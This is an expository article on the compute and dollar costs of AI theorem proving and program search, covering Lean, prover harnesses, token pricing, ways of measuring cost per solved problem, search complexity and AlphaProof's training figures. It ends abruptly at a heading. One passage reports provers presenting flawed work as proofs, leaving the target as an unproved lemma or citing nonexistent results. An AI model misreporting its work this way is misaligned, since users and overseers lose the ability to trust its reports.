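# The compute cost of AI theorem proving and program search in research mathematics

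## How the systems work and how their cost is measured

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives as an early demonstration a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1956, which searched for proofs in symbolic logic. For decades afterwards, such programs did well only in restricted kinds of logic or needed an expert to steer them. AI systems built on large language models now solve open problems in research mathematics, often with proofs that a computer can check. Related systems discover new constructions and algorithms by writing and scoring large numbers of programs. People who report the compute cost of "one solved problem" often mean quite different things by it.

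### Formal proofs, Lean and Mathlib

A proof in a journal is written in prose and skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. Referees decide whether the argument holds. A formal proof sets out every definition and inference in a language with exact rules, so a program can check it.

Most current AI provers write in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. At its center sits the kernel, a small program that, in the words of the reference manual for Lean, "does nothing other than check proof terms". People rarely write those terms by hand. They write tactics, which are short commands such as "argue by induction" or "finish this by arithmetic". Each tactic produces a term, and the kernel checks the term. A faulty tactic can therefore waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem past the kernel. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

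```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *a* is twice some number and *b* is twice some number, then so is *a* + *b*. The proof starts after `by`. Two lines give the names *k* and *m* to the halves of *a* and *b*, and the last line gives *k* + *m* as half of the sum and uses a tactic, `omega`, for the arithmetic. If someone replaces the proof with `sorry`, Lean still compiles the file but marks the theorem as unproved. AI provers usually receive problems in that form.

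Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. It holds 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. Provers do worse on mathematics that the library lacks. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a prover on 450 statements from graduate probability theory. The prover succeeded on 111 of the 114 statements that used existing definitions, but only 243 of the 336 about objects that Mathlib does not yet define.

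When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use, but no checker can settle whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prover "disproved" a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about the shape of spaces, because whoever wrote it in Lean had left out a hypothesis. A proof might also trick the software, and the developers of Lean put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious code. Their strictest check builds the proof in an isolated environment, compares its statement with a trusted copy and runs the proof through the kernel again.

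### The model, the harness and the evaluator

A language model alone produces text. To turn it into a prover, developers put it in a harness, which consists of the tools, instructions and control loop around the model. The harness of Moalla and colleagues, also named h1, is among the simplest. The model reasons, edits the Lean file, and receives the compiler's errors and the goals still open. In the theorem above, a model that offered *k* × *m* instead of *k* + *m* would see an error on the last line and could correct it. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of proof separately. Once it submits the file, a separate validator checks the result. If the validator rejects it, another call to a language model condenses the transcript into a summary of progress and failed approaches, and the loop resumes from the current file.

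The compiler matters because models can present flawed arguments as proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in failed runs, its prover often reworded the target as a helper lemma and left that lemma unproved, marked with a `sorry`. Other failed proofs relied on "known results" that did not exist.

The loop does not stop on its own when a problem is too hard for the model. Successful attempts in h1 took up to 1,123 rounds of summary and restart, and up to 95 hours, so a long run without a proof is weak evidence of failure. Developers therefore set a budget cap, the most that one attempt may spend before it counts as failed. Nearly all the money is spent on the model. In single-agent runs of the Eureka prover, model calls also took 86% of the time, while Lean took about 9%.

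Program search, the other family, suits problems that ask for an object, such as the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a line. A language model writes many programs that each output such a set. An evaluator, which takes the place of the proof checker, confirms that the set obeys the rule and counts its points. The search then builds on the best programs so far. The evaluator's score separates near misses from hopeless attempts, whereas a proof only passes or fails. When Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to evolve proofs in the same way, they therefore had to add language models that ranked unfinished proofs by plausibility. Program search can show that a set of 50 points is possible, but someone still has to prove that 51 is not.

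### Chips, tokens and dollars

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model. They or their customers use inference compute each time the model works on a problem. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specially trained prover, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives tens of thousands of TPU-days for training and several TPU-days for a single hard problem (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). Some of the work on a single problem is training on that problem alone, which counts as inference compute because nobody else benefits from it. The initial training compute matters less when more problems share it. If a model is used on only ten problems, training takes far more compute than inference. A general-purpose model's training is shared among millions of users, and a mathematician sees only the price of using the model.

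The unit closest to the hardware is the chip-hour, one processor running for one hour. Multiplied by a rental rate, it gives dollars. *Beyond the Library* (2026) contains a full conversion for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open prover that makes 1,024 attempts at each problem:

- 1,024 attempts × 6,752 tokens = 6.91 million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.
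- At the speed of the machine in question, that takes about 6.1 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour.
- 6.1 GPU-hours × $3.00 = $18.30 per problem.

Each step relies on an assumption, since speed and rental rates both vary with the hardware. For Seed-Prover 1.5, a different prover that runs on weaker chips, *Beyond the Library* uses a rate of $0.70 an hour and estimates a cost of about $169 per problem. Ganguly and colleagues quote an outside estimate of $300 for the same prover.

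Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the sums and products a chip performs, would be a steadier unit. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per token for each parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers adjusted in training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so its 6.91 million tokens take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Converting this to chip-hours means dividing by the chip's speed and by the share of that speed reached in real use, which is often small. Moalla and colleagues would have preferred to compare provers in FLOPs, but they used dollars, as most people do, because companies with closed models rarely disclose enough to count FLOPs.

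Those dollar figures usually come from token prices, which differ widely by type of token. OpenAI says it bills for fresh input, cached input and output, each at its own price. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Anthropic's rate card, and the prices that two of the research teams used.

| Dollars per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
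| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (shorter prompts) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 | Moalla and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | Ganguly and colleagues |

Output costs most because a model generates one token at a time, and every new token requires another pass through the network. Input is cheaper because the chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once. Cached input is text the provider already processed in an earlier request. The provider stores the intermediate results, and reusing them takes a small fraction of the work. Providers may also charge for storing them. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep them for five minutes.

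A prover benefits from caching more than most software does, because its harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. At the GPT-6 Astra prices above, a hypothetical attempt that uses 20 million cached tokens, 500,000 fresh tokens and 300,000 output tokens costs $20 + $5 + $15 = $40. Without the cache, it would cost $220. Token count alone is therefore a poor guide to cost. In the solved problems of the Eureka runs, cached context made up 97% of the tokens and 20% of the cost, while the model's reasoning made up about 1% of the tokens and half the cost.

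An API-equivalent cost is calculated from recorded tokens and a public price list (an API is the interface through which customers' programs use a model). It can differ from what anyone paid. For example, Ganguly and colleagues ran their model on a university supercomputer and paid nothing for tokens, so their dollar figures are what DeepSeek would have charged a customer. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that run Lean and the people who write the statements. They also change with list prices. Moalla and colleagues priced GPT-5.6 Sol at its launch rates of $5 for input and $30 for output, but OpenAI has since listed it at $4 and $20, so the same run would now have a lower API-equivalent cost.

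### Three prices for one solved problem

Suppose a team runs a prover once on each of 100 open problems, with a cap of $50 per attempt. The prover solves four, at $12, $18, $22 and $28, and the other 96 attempts reach the cap. The team has spent $80 on successes and $4,800 on failures. The average cost per solved problem is $20 if only the successful attempts are included, and $1,220 if the failures are included too.

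| Price | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful attempt | spending on successful attempts ÷ number of successful attempts | $80 ÷ 4 = $20 |
| Mean cost with failures included | spending on all attempts ÷ number of problems tried | $4,880 ÷ 100 = $48.80 |
| Cost per resolution | spending on all attempts ÷ number of problems proved or disproved | $4,880 ÷ 4 = $1,220 |

All three answers are correct, and the last is 61 times the first. Repeating one of the four successes should cost about $20. A run over a hundred similar problems should cost $48.80 per problem. Getting any one new theorem should cost $1,220. The cost per resolution equals the mean cost per problem tried divided by the share of problems solved, so the gap between these two costs grows as the success rate falls. The gap is small when a prover solves nearly every problem. For example, the Eureka runs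 cost $0.153 per problem tried and $0.162 per problem proved ($307.24 in total divided by 1,896 proofs).

Of the three measures, the cost per resolution best reflects the price of new mathematics, but it depends on the problem list and the spending cap as well as the prover. Adding 100 hopeless problems to the list doubles it to $2,470. Cutting the cap to $25 lowers it to about $826, because each failure costs half as much, but the team loses the theorem that needed $28.

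Nor does the figure reveal what a second attempt would bring. For a single problem, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected price of one correct solution as

expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds.

A prover with a 4% chance of solving a problem on each attempt needs 25 independent attempts on average. If it has no chance, more attempts won't help. Suppose a team runs a prover once on each of 100 problems and it solves four. The team can't tell from that one pass whether every problem had a 4% chance of being solved, or four were easy and 96 impossible. It should run the list again in the first case, but doing so would waste money in the second.

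Published papers differ in which of these costs they report. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by cost per solved lemma, dividing all spending, including spending on failures, by the number of lemmas solved. When comparing versions of their prover, Tsoukalas and colleagues included in the cost of each proof the parallel attempts that had not succeeded by the time it was found, but excluded groups of attempts that produced no proof. They acknowledge that their figures miss "the full cost of discovery". Moalla and colleagues change conventions between tables to match the earlier results they are comparing against.

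Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* independent attempts, but one attempt may be a single reply from a model or days of work. Moalla and colleagues cite two provers whose results are both labeled pass@1, although one allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan within the attempt and the other allows 50 rounds of work.

### What counts as research level

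"Research level" here means an open problem whose solution would merit publication. Competition and examination problems do not qualify, however hard, because they have already been solved. This excludes PutnamBench, a standard test for provers that consists of 672 Lean versions of problems from the Putnam, a yearly contest for undergraduates. It also excludes FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Solutions to such problems may be in the model's training data, and Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure how much that exposure affects benchmark results. An open problem may be false or have no proof within reach, so a prover may use its whole budget without producing a result.

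The definition also leaves out formalization of known theorems, which can take far more work than finding a short new proof. Jiang and colleagues treat benchmark theorems, formalization projects and claims of new research as different achievements that can't be placed on a single scale of ability. They add that a checked proof does not show that a result is new or important. Establishing novelty requires a literature search, and importance is a matter of judgment. Lists of open problems include some that experts have worked on for decades and others that hardly anyone has tried, and the kernel checks proofs of both in the same way.

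## Why the cost of search grows with difficulty

Checking a finished proof takes little compute, but finding one takes much more because the possible wrong turns multiply with each step. If a prover has *b* choices at every step and the shortest proof has *D* steps, there are *b*ᴰ sequences of that length, and a program without a way to rank the choices has to try a large share of them. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, use *b*ᴰ as a rough estimate of search time.

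If a proof has 20 steps and there are 10 choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that tries a million per second would need about 3 million years to try them all. A proof one step longer would take about 30 million years, and a computer ten times as fast could search only one step further in the same time.

### Guided search

A language model makes the search smaller by ranking the choices at each step. Suppose the prover keeps only the top two of the ten choices, and the right one is always among them. A 20-step proof then leaves 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which the same computer tries in a second. Pruning can also remove the right step, and the prover then needs a longer proof. If the new proof is twice as long, at 40 steps, the search takes 13 days.

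Most models give each choice a probability. Levin tree search, the algorithm in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), multiplies the probabilities along each path and expands the path with the lowest ratio of depth to that product. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) restates the algorithm's guarantee that it visits at most 1 + *d*/π positions before it reaches a solution at depth *d* whose path has probability π. If a model gives every correct step a probability of 90%, finding a 20-step proof takes at most about 165 visits. For a proof five times as long, the limit is about 3.8 million visits, or about 23,000 times as many.

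Barkeshli and colleagues therefore keep the exponential form for good provers too, but with an "effective" number of choices per step that may be only a little above 1. With 2 effective choices per step, ten times the compute adds about 3 steps to the longest proof within reach. With 1.1, it adds about 24. A better model can reach longer proofs with the same compute, but the compute needed still grows exponentially with proof length.

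### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A lemma halfway through a proof turns one search of *D* steps into two searches of *D*/2. With *m* equal parts, the cost falls from *b*ᴰ to *m* × *b*^(*D*/*m*). For the proof with 10 choices and 20 steps:

| Parts | Sequences to try | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁵ | 0.4 seconds |
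| 10 | 10 × 10² | 0.001 seconds |

The table covers the case where the prover is given the right lemmas. In practice, the prover has to find them, and it also spends compute on wrong ones. Orseau and colleagues give an example with two choices per step and a solution 100 steps down. Halfway down, 1,000 positions carry a clue, but only one of them leads to the solution. A search that ignores the clues faces 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints. A search that first finds all the clues and then searches below each one takes about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ steps, including those spent on the 999 useless clues. That is about 560 billion times fewer.

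Their own algorithm divides its effort among searches that start from every position, in proportion to how promising each position seems. In the best case, with *q* well-placed starting points, a search that would otherwise take time *T* takes about *q* × *T*^(1/*q*), the same saving as in the table. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra work caused by misleading clues in general, and that in the worst case the work grows in proportion to the number of clues. They left open how a program would judge which positions are promising. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) trained programs to do this in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, and their search worked on problems where a method that generates explicit subgoals failed.

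A prover that chooses steps well gains less from splitting a proof into lemmas. At 1.1 effective choices per step, a 100-step proof takes about 13,800 tries in one piece and 43 in four pieces. Splitting reduces the number of tries by a factor of roughly 320, compared with 250 trillion for the four-part split in the table, so far fewer bad plans would cancel the benefit.

Reusing lemmas also saves work. Suppose a proof uses one lemma twice, that lemma uses another twice, and so on for 30 levels. A prover that stores its lemmas proves each of the 30 once, while one that writes everything out in full proves the last one about a billion times. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib, about 600 lines, would expand to 10¹⁰⁴ lines if written out in basic terms with nothing shared. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat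 and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, show that the same duplication affects training. Under their bounds, exponentially fewer example proofs can suffice for a prover that learns to reuse lemmas. These are upper bounds, so a prover without lemmas might need fewer examples than its bound suggests. It could also avoid the duplication altogether if it recognized repeated goals. Storing lemmas can also add work, since each one adds a choice at every later step.

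*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that uses cost estimates to guide its search. The cost of a plan is the total cost of its lemmas, because it needs all of them, while the cost of a goal is that of its cheapest plan. The prover generates a new plan when the estimated cost of doing so is clearly lower than that of the best plan so far. On a set of Putnam problems, it cost 34% less than a prover that worked in one long conversation.

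### The worst case and the theorems people care about

Computer scientists study a precise version of the prover's task, which is to decide whether a given statement has a proof within a given length limit. (*Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems* (2022) considers the opposite case, statements with no proof that short.) This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed proof quickly. It is as hard as any problem in NP because any puzzle with quickly checkable solutions can be turned into the statement that the puzzle has a solution, and a solution written out with its check is a short proof of that statement. A method that was fast on every statement would therefore be fast on all such puzzles, which would mean that P = NP, and most researchers doubt that. However, NP-completeness alone does not prove that search must take exponential time.

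Other statements may be infeasible to prove because even their shortest proofs are enormous. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) explains that a system with reasonably short proofs for every valid formula of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") exists only if NP equals a related class, coNP, which most researchers also doubt.

These results are about the hardest statements of each length, which mathematicians rarely study. A typical hard case is the claim that some long, patternless formula has no solution. Barkeshli and colleagues place such claims outside human mathematics because their proofs have no structure that definitions and lemmas could compress. They think people find long proofs both because they pick statements with findable proofs and because they have clever methods, but nobody has a theory of how much each contributes. Azerbayev (2022),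 in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, describes the mathematician's research program on why people can find the proofs they do, and considers the question barely studied.

Search is less likely to succeed on open problems than on mathematical problems in general. If a problem has an easily found proof and people have looked for one, it has probably already been solved.

### The law of repeated attempts

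A simpler theory ignores what happens inside an attempt and gives it a single number, its probability of success *p*. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Let *E* be the average number of attempts needed to find a proof. The prover always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and must start again, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. When *p* = 4%, the average is 25 attempts, but 25 attempts produce a proof only 64% of the time, and a 95% chance of success requires 74 attempts.

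This law and the *b*ᴰ estimate describe the same growth. If a prover gets each of *D* steps right with probability *s*, then *p* = *s*ᴰ and the expected number of attempts is (1/*s*)ᴰ.

A benchmark mixes problems with widely varying values of *p*, so its curve looks very different from the curve for a single problem. The table compares two invented benchmarks, both with an average *p* of 11%. In the first, every problem has that *p*. In the second, *p* is 50% for a fifth of the problems, and 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005% for the other four fifths.

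| Attempts per problem | Solved, all problems alike | Solved, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 29% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 88% |

On the mixed benchmark, each further gain of about 20 points took ten times as many attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average *p* into the formula gives an upper limit on the share solved, and that any spread in difficulty lowers the true share below that limit.

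Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made it well known that the share of problems solved climbs slowly with the number of attempts, *k*. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from small open models and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. A model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of the curves fit a formula in which the logarithm of the share solved follows a power law, so its magnitude shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of *k*. The fit was worst on the problems written in Lean. On a set of programming contest problems, every model in one family, Pythia, still scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

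The gains also depended on having a checker. For one model on the mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Lean's kernel can check formal proofs, but proofs in prose have no such checker.

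The power law was puzzling because the formula for a single problem predicts that the failure rate falls exponentially with more attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that individual problems do follow this formula, and that the power law came from the hardest problems in the benchmark. After *k* attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those whose chance of success per attempt, *p*, is below about 1/*k*. If the share of problems below any small *p* is proportional to *p*ᵃ, the unsolved share falls roughly as 1/*k*ᵃ. With *a* = 0.3, each halving of the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

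Extrapolating such a curve from a small experiment is risky. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, can extend an early trend that does not last. Suppose the unsolved share after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.08% of problems remain unsolved after 10,000. The true figure is 4%, about fifty times as many. The paper's method instead estimates the whole distribution of *p* and makes more attempts on hard problems, which gave better predictions in the paper's tests. It assumes fresh attempts with a fixed *p* strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes provers that use the compiler's errors to revise their work, as most current provers do, unless a whole run, including revisions, counts as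 one attempt.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A team with a fixed budget can lengthen its attempts (depth) or make more of them (breadth). If an attempt that costs *L* dollars succeeds with probability *p*(*L*), one proof costs *L*/*p*(*L*) on average, and the best length is the one with the lowest ratio. Here is an invented example:

| Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost of a proof |
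|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $10 | 5% | $200 |
| $100 | 20% | $500 |

Increasing the spending on a single attempt from $1 to $10 multiplies the chance of success by 50, so one $10 attempt is better than ten $1 attempts. Going from $10 to $100 multiplies the chance by only 4, so ten separate $10 attempts would do better than one $100 attempt.

Depth, meaning fewer but longer attempts, should work better than breadth when a proof needs a long chain of ideas, because attempts that all stop short of the end fail however many there are. Depth also works better when a prover can keep what it has finished. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a prover gets each one right 90% of the time. If it notices mistakes only at the end and then has to start over, it needs on average about 38,000 attempts, or 3.8 million steps. If Lean checks each block of ten steps and the prover keeps the blocks that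 pass, it needs about 290 steps. Breadth should work better when an early decision settles the outcome, because further work adds little after a bad choice of strategy, while a fresh start may bring a better one.

The formula for repeated attempts overstates the benefit of making more attempts, because failures tend to recur on the same problems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on every possible set of numbers in templated word problems. The failures were concentrated on a few inputs and happened again when the models retried them.

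If a problem is equally likely to have *p* = 4% or *p* = 0, its average *p* is 2%. The chance of success within 100 attempts is 49%, since half the time no attempt can work, but putting the average into the formula gives 87%. Each failure also makes it more likely that *p* = 0. After 100 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 2% to about 0.07%.

More attempts keep raising the chance of finding at least one proof, as long as *p* is above zero. The rule of thumb in *UpSkill* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic for theorem proving. It treats *k* attempts whose outcomes have correlation ρ as equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so with ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts count as about 9, and no number of attempts counts as more than 10. Bay and Yearick derive the same expression and show that it exactly describes how precisely repeated attempts measure a success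 rate, which is a different question. They also compared five separate runs of a small model on 500 competition problems and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed from run to run. Almost all the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. If that holds for provers on open problems, running the same prover again is close to an independent attempt with the same chance of success, which may be negligible. A different model, a new plan or a useful lemma could change that chance.

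### The success rate of an unsolved problem

None of these formulas can predict how much compute a particular open problem will take, because their inputs are unknown until somebody solves it. The length of the problem's statement does not help either, because in any formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no computable function of a provable statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

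Failed attempts only set an upper bound on *p*. After 100 independent failures, a *p* of up to about 3% is still plausible. If each attempt costs $50, the expected cost of a proof could be as low as $1,700, or the method might never find one at any cost. Schaeffer and colleagues have the same problem on benchmarks, where they cannot measure any *p* smaller than one divided by the number of samples. They count the problems with no successes and assume that the distribution of *p* keeps a regular shape below that point. Such a fit can estimate how many of a thousand similar problems would be solved within 10,000 attempts each, but it can't identify which ones, and an open problem may not resemble the problems used for the fit.

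## What developers report about specially trained provers

Before general-purpose models could write Lean reliably, developers built provers by training models on formal proofs. Their papers give some of the earliest figures for the compute used to produce a proof. The most detailed account is Google DeepMind's description of AlphaProof, published in *Nature* in November 2025.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

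*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that guides a search through Lean proofs. DeepMind first trained it on 300 billion tokens of text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The network takes the goals still open in a proof, proposes six tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean runs the tactics, the program discards those that fail, and the search continues from the most promising positions.

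A tactic often splits one goal into several. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step. Kripner and Straka (2026) built a small open prover on the same plan, and explain in *NanoProof* that the search handles these goals separately. It needs only one working tactic for each goal, but must then prove every goal that the tactic leaves.

The main training used reinforcement learning, which takes far more problems than people have written in Lean, so DeepMind translated about 80 million statements into Lean automatically, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. A scheduler gave statements at the edge of the network's ability 1,000 times the weight of those the network could already prove reliably. After each failure on a statement, the next search was 17% larger.

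AlphaProof can keep learning on a hard problem after its main training has ended, which DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, the system generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and related lemmas. It then repeats the training loop on these variants to produce a network specialized in the target problem. The law of repeated attempts assumes a fixed chance of success, whereas this method uses compute to raise it. Discussing AlphaProof's first results on the Lean community's chat forum (Rute and Josephson, 2024), Rute could name only one earlier system, TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

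Those first results came from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, a score that Google DeepMind (2024) described as equivalent to a silver medal.

### The training bill

AlphaProof's training took about 180,000 TPU-days, according to figures that Kripner and Straka take from the *Nature* paper. Translating problems into Lean took 100,000 of these, and reinforcement learning took 80,000. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives "tens of thousands", which is therefore too low.

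The cost of this compute can be estimated from a later DeepMind paper. When Tsoukalas and colleagues used AlphaProof as a tool in 2026, it took about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, which they valued at $60, or $2.18 per TPU-hour (about $52 per TPU-day). This rate is for one type of TPU, the v6e. If it also applies to the earlier experiments, as the conversions below assume, training cost about $9.4 million. DeepMind spent more than half of that, $5.2 million, on creating the problems through translation, at about 7 cents per statement, and the rest on learning from them.

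Kripner and Straka also list 10 TPU-days for the initial training on text, which looks far too small. The supplement to the *Nature* paper lists 3 million training steps with 4,096 texts in each, which would probably take more than 1,000 TPU-days even at a chip's full speed. Correcting it would add only a few percent to the total.

Few other developers disclose as much. Kripner and Straka collected these figures for provers that use the same kind of search:

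| Prover | Training compute |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 180,000 TPU-days |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 1,260 GPU-days (A100) |
| ABEL | 96 GPU-days (A100) |
| NanoProof | about 10 GPU-days (A100 and MI250) |

Kripner and Straka's system, NanoProof, solves about half of MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate problems, but they say it is not strong enough for IMO or PutnamBench problems. They trained it from scratch, but its compute total, unlike AlphaProof's, leaves out translating problems into Lean. They used an existing collection of translated problems, whose developers did not disclose how much compute it took to make. Most recent provers start from an existing language model, and their reported budgets leave out the compute used to train that model. For BFS-Prover, one such system, Kripner and Straka estimate that training the underlying model took about 2,000 times as much compute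 as training and testing NanoProof.

### What more compute per problem bought

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof at four compute budgets on past IMO problems and a set of Putnam problems. The two smaller budgets covered only tree search, and the two larger ones included test-time reinforcement learning. The dollar amounts in the table use the $60 rate.

| Share solved | 2 TPU-minutes ($0.07) | 12 TPU-hours ($26) | 50 TPU-days ($2,618) | 500 TPU-days ($26,182) |
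|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

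The share of combinatorics problems solved hardly rose with the budget. At $26,182 per problem, it was still smaller than the share of IMO algebra problems solved at 7 cents each. Oddly, the share of Putnam geometry problems solved falls as the budget rises from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days. The 39.5% may be an error, since the same number appears for number theory at that budget. Some fields also have few problems. The last two results for linear algebra would fit 5 and 7 problems solved out of 18, so a few lucky proofs could change the percentages considerably.

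In a set of 100 problems, one percentage point is one more problem solved. For IMO number theory, raising the budget from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days adds $2,592 per problem, or $259,200 for 100 problems. It solves 9 more of them, at $28,800 each. The same calculation for every field gives the price of one additional solution:

| Price of one more solution | 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours | 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days | 50 to 500 TPU-days |
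|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | $315 | $17,500 | $501,000 |
| IMO combinatorics | $1,140 | $63,200 | $873,000 |
| IMO number theory | $115 | $28,800 | $436,000 |
| Putnam algebra | $183 | $34,600 | $184,000 |
| Putnam analysis | $900 | $29,500 | $189,000 |
| Putnam geometry | $74 | fewer solved | $471,000 |
| Putnam linear algebra | $13,100 | $23,400 | $212,000 |
| Putnam number theory | $212 | $14,300 | $259,000 |

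These prices assume that every problem uses its full budget. A team could spend less by trying the small budget first and using the larger one only on problems that remain unsolved. In IMO number theory, 38.7% of problems would then go on to the 50 TPU-day stage, and each additional solution would cost about $11,300 instead of $28,800. The cost per additional solution would still rise steeply from stage to stage. Increasing the compute tenfold, from 50 to 500 TPU-days, added only 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the field. Slow gains are expected on a benchmark that mixes problems of very different difficulty.

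The results don't show how much of the gain came from test-time learning. In linear algebra, 360 times as much search raised the share of problems solved by only 0.2 percentage points, and the next stage, which used learning, raised it by another 11. This suggests that learning found proofs that search alone would have missed, but that stage also used 100 times as much compute, and the supplement gives no result for 50 TPU-days of search alone.

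### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Hilbert

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals and write complete Lean proofs without tree search. Lean checks each proof only once it is finished. If the proof fails, the prover starts again, up to 1,024 times.

The developers did not disclose the training compute. *Beyond the Library*, an outside paper, estimates the prover's cost at about $18 per problem attempted. The prover solved 47 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, so each proof cost about $262.

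Hilbert uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to reason about the problem in ordinary language, and Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained on Lean, to write the formal proofs. It solved 462 PutnamBench problems, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It used an average of 24.4 million tokens per solved problem, which excludes the tokens spent on the 210 problems it didn't solve.

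Outside estimates of Hilbert's cost range from $39 to $244. *Beyond the Library* assigns 64% of the tokens to Gemini, a share taken from runs on an easier benchmark, and prices them at $2.50 per million. The resulting $39 excludes the Lean model. The $244 is a third-party estimate in a table by Ganguly and colleagues, and it equals the price of 24.4 million tokens at $10 per million. If it was calculated that way, both estimates use the same token total and differ only in which tokens they count and at what price.

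### Seed-Prover

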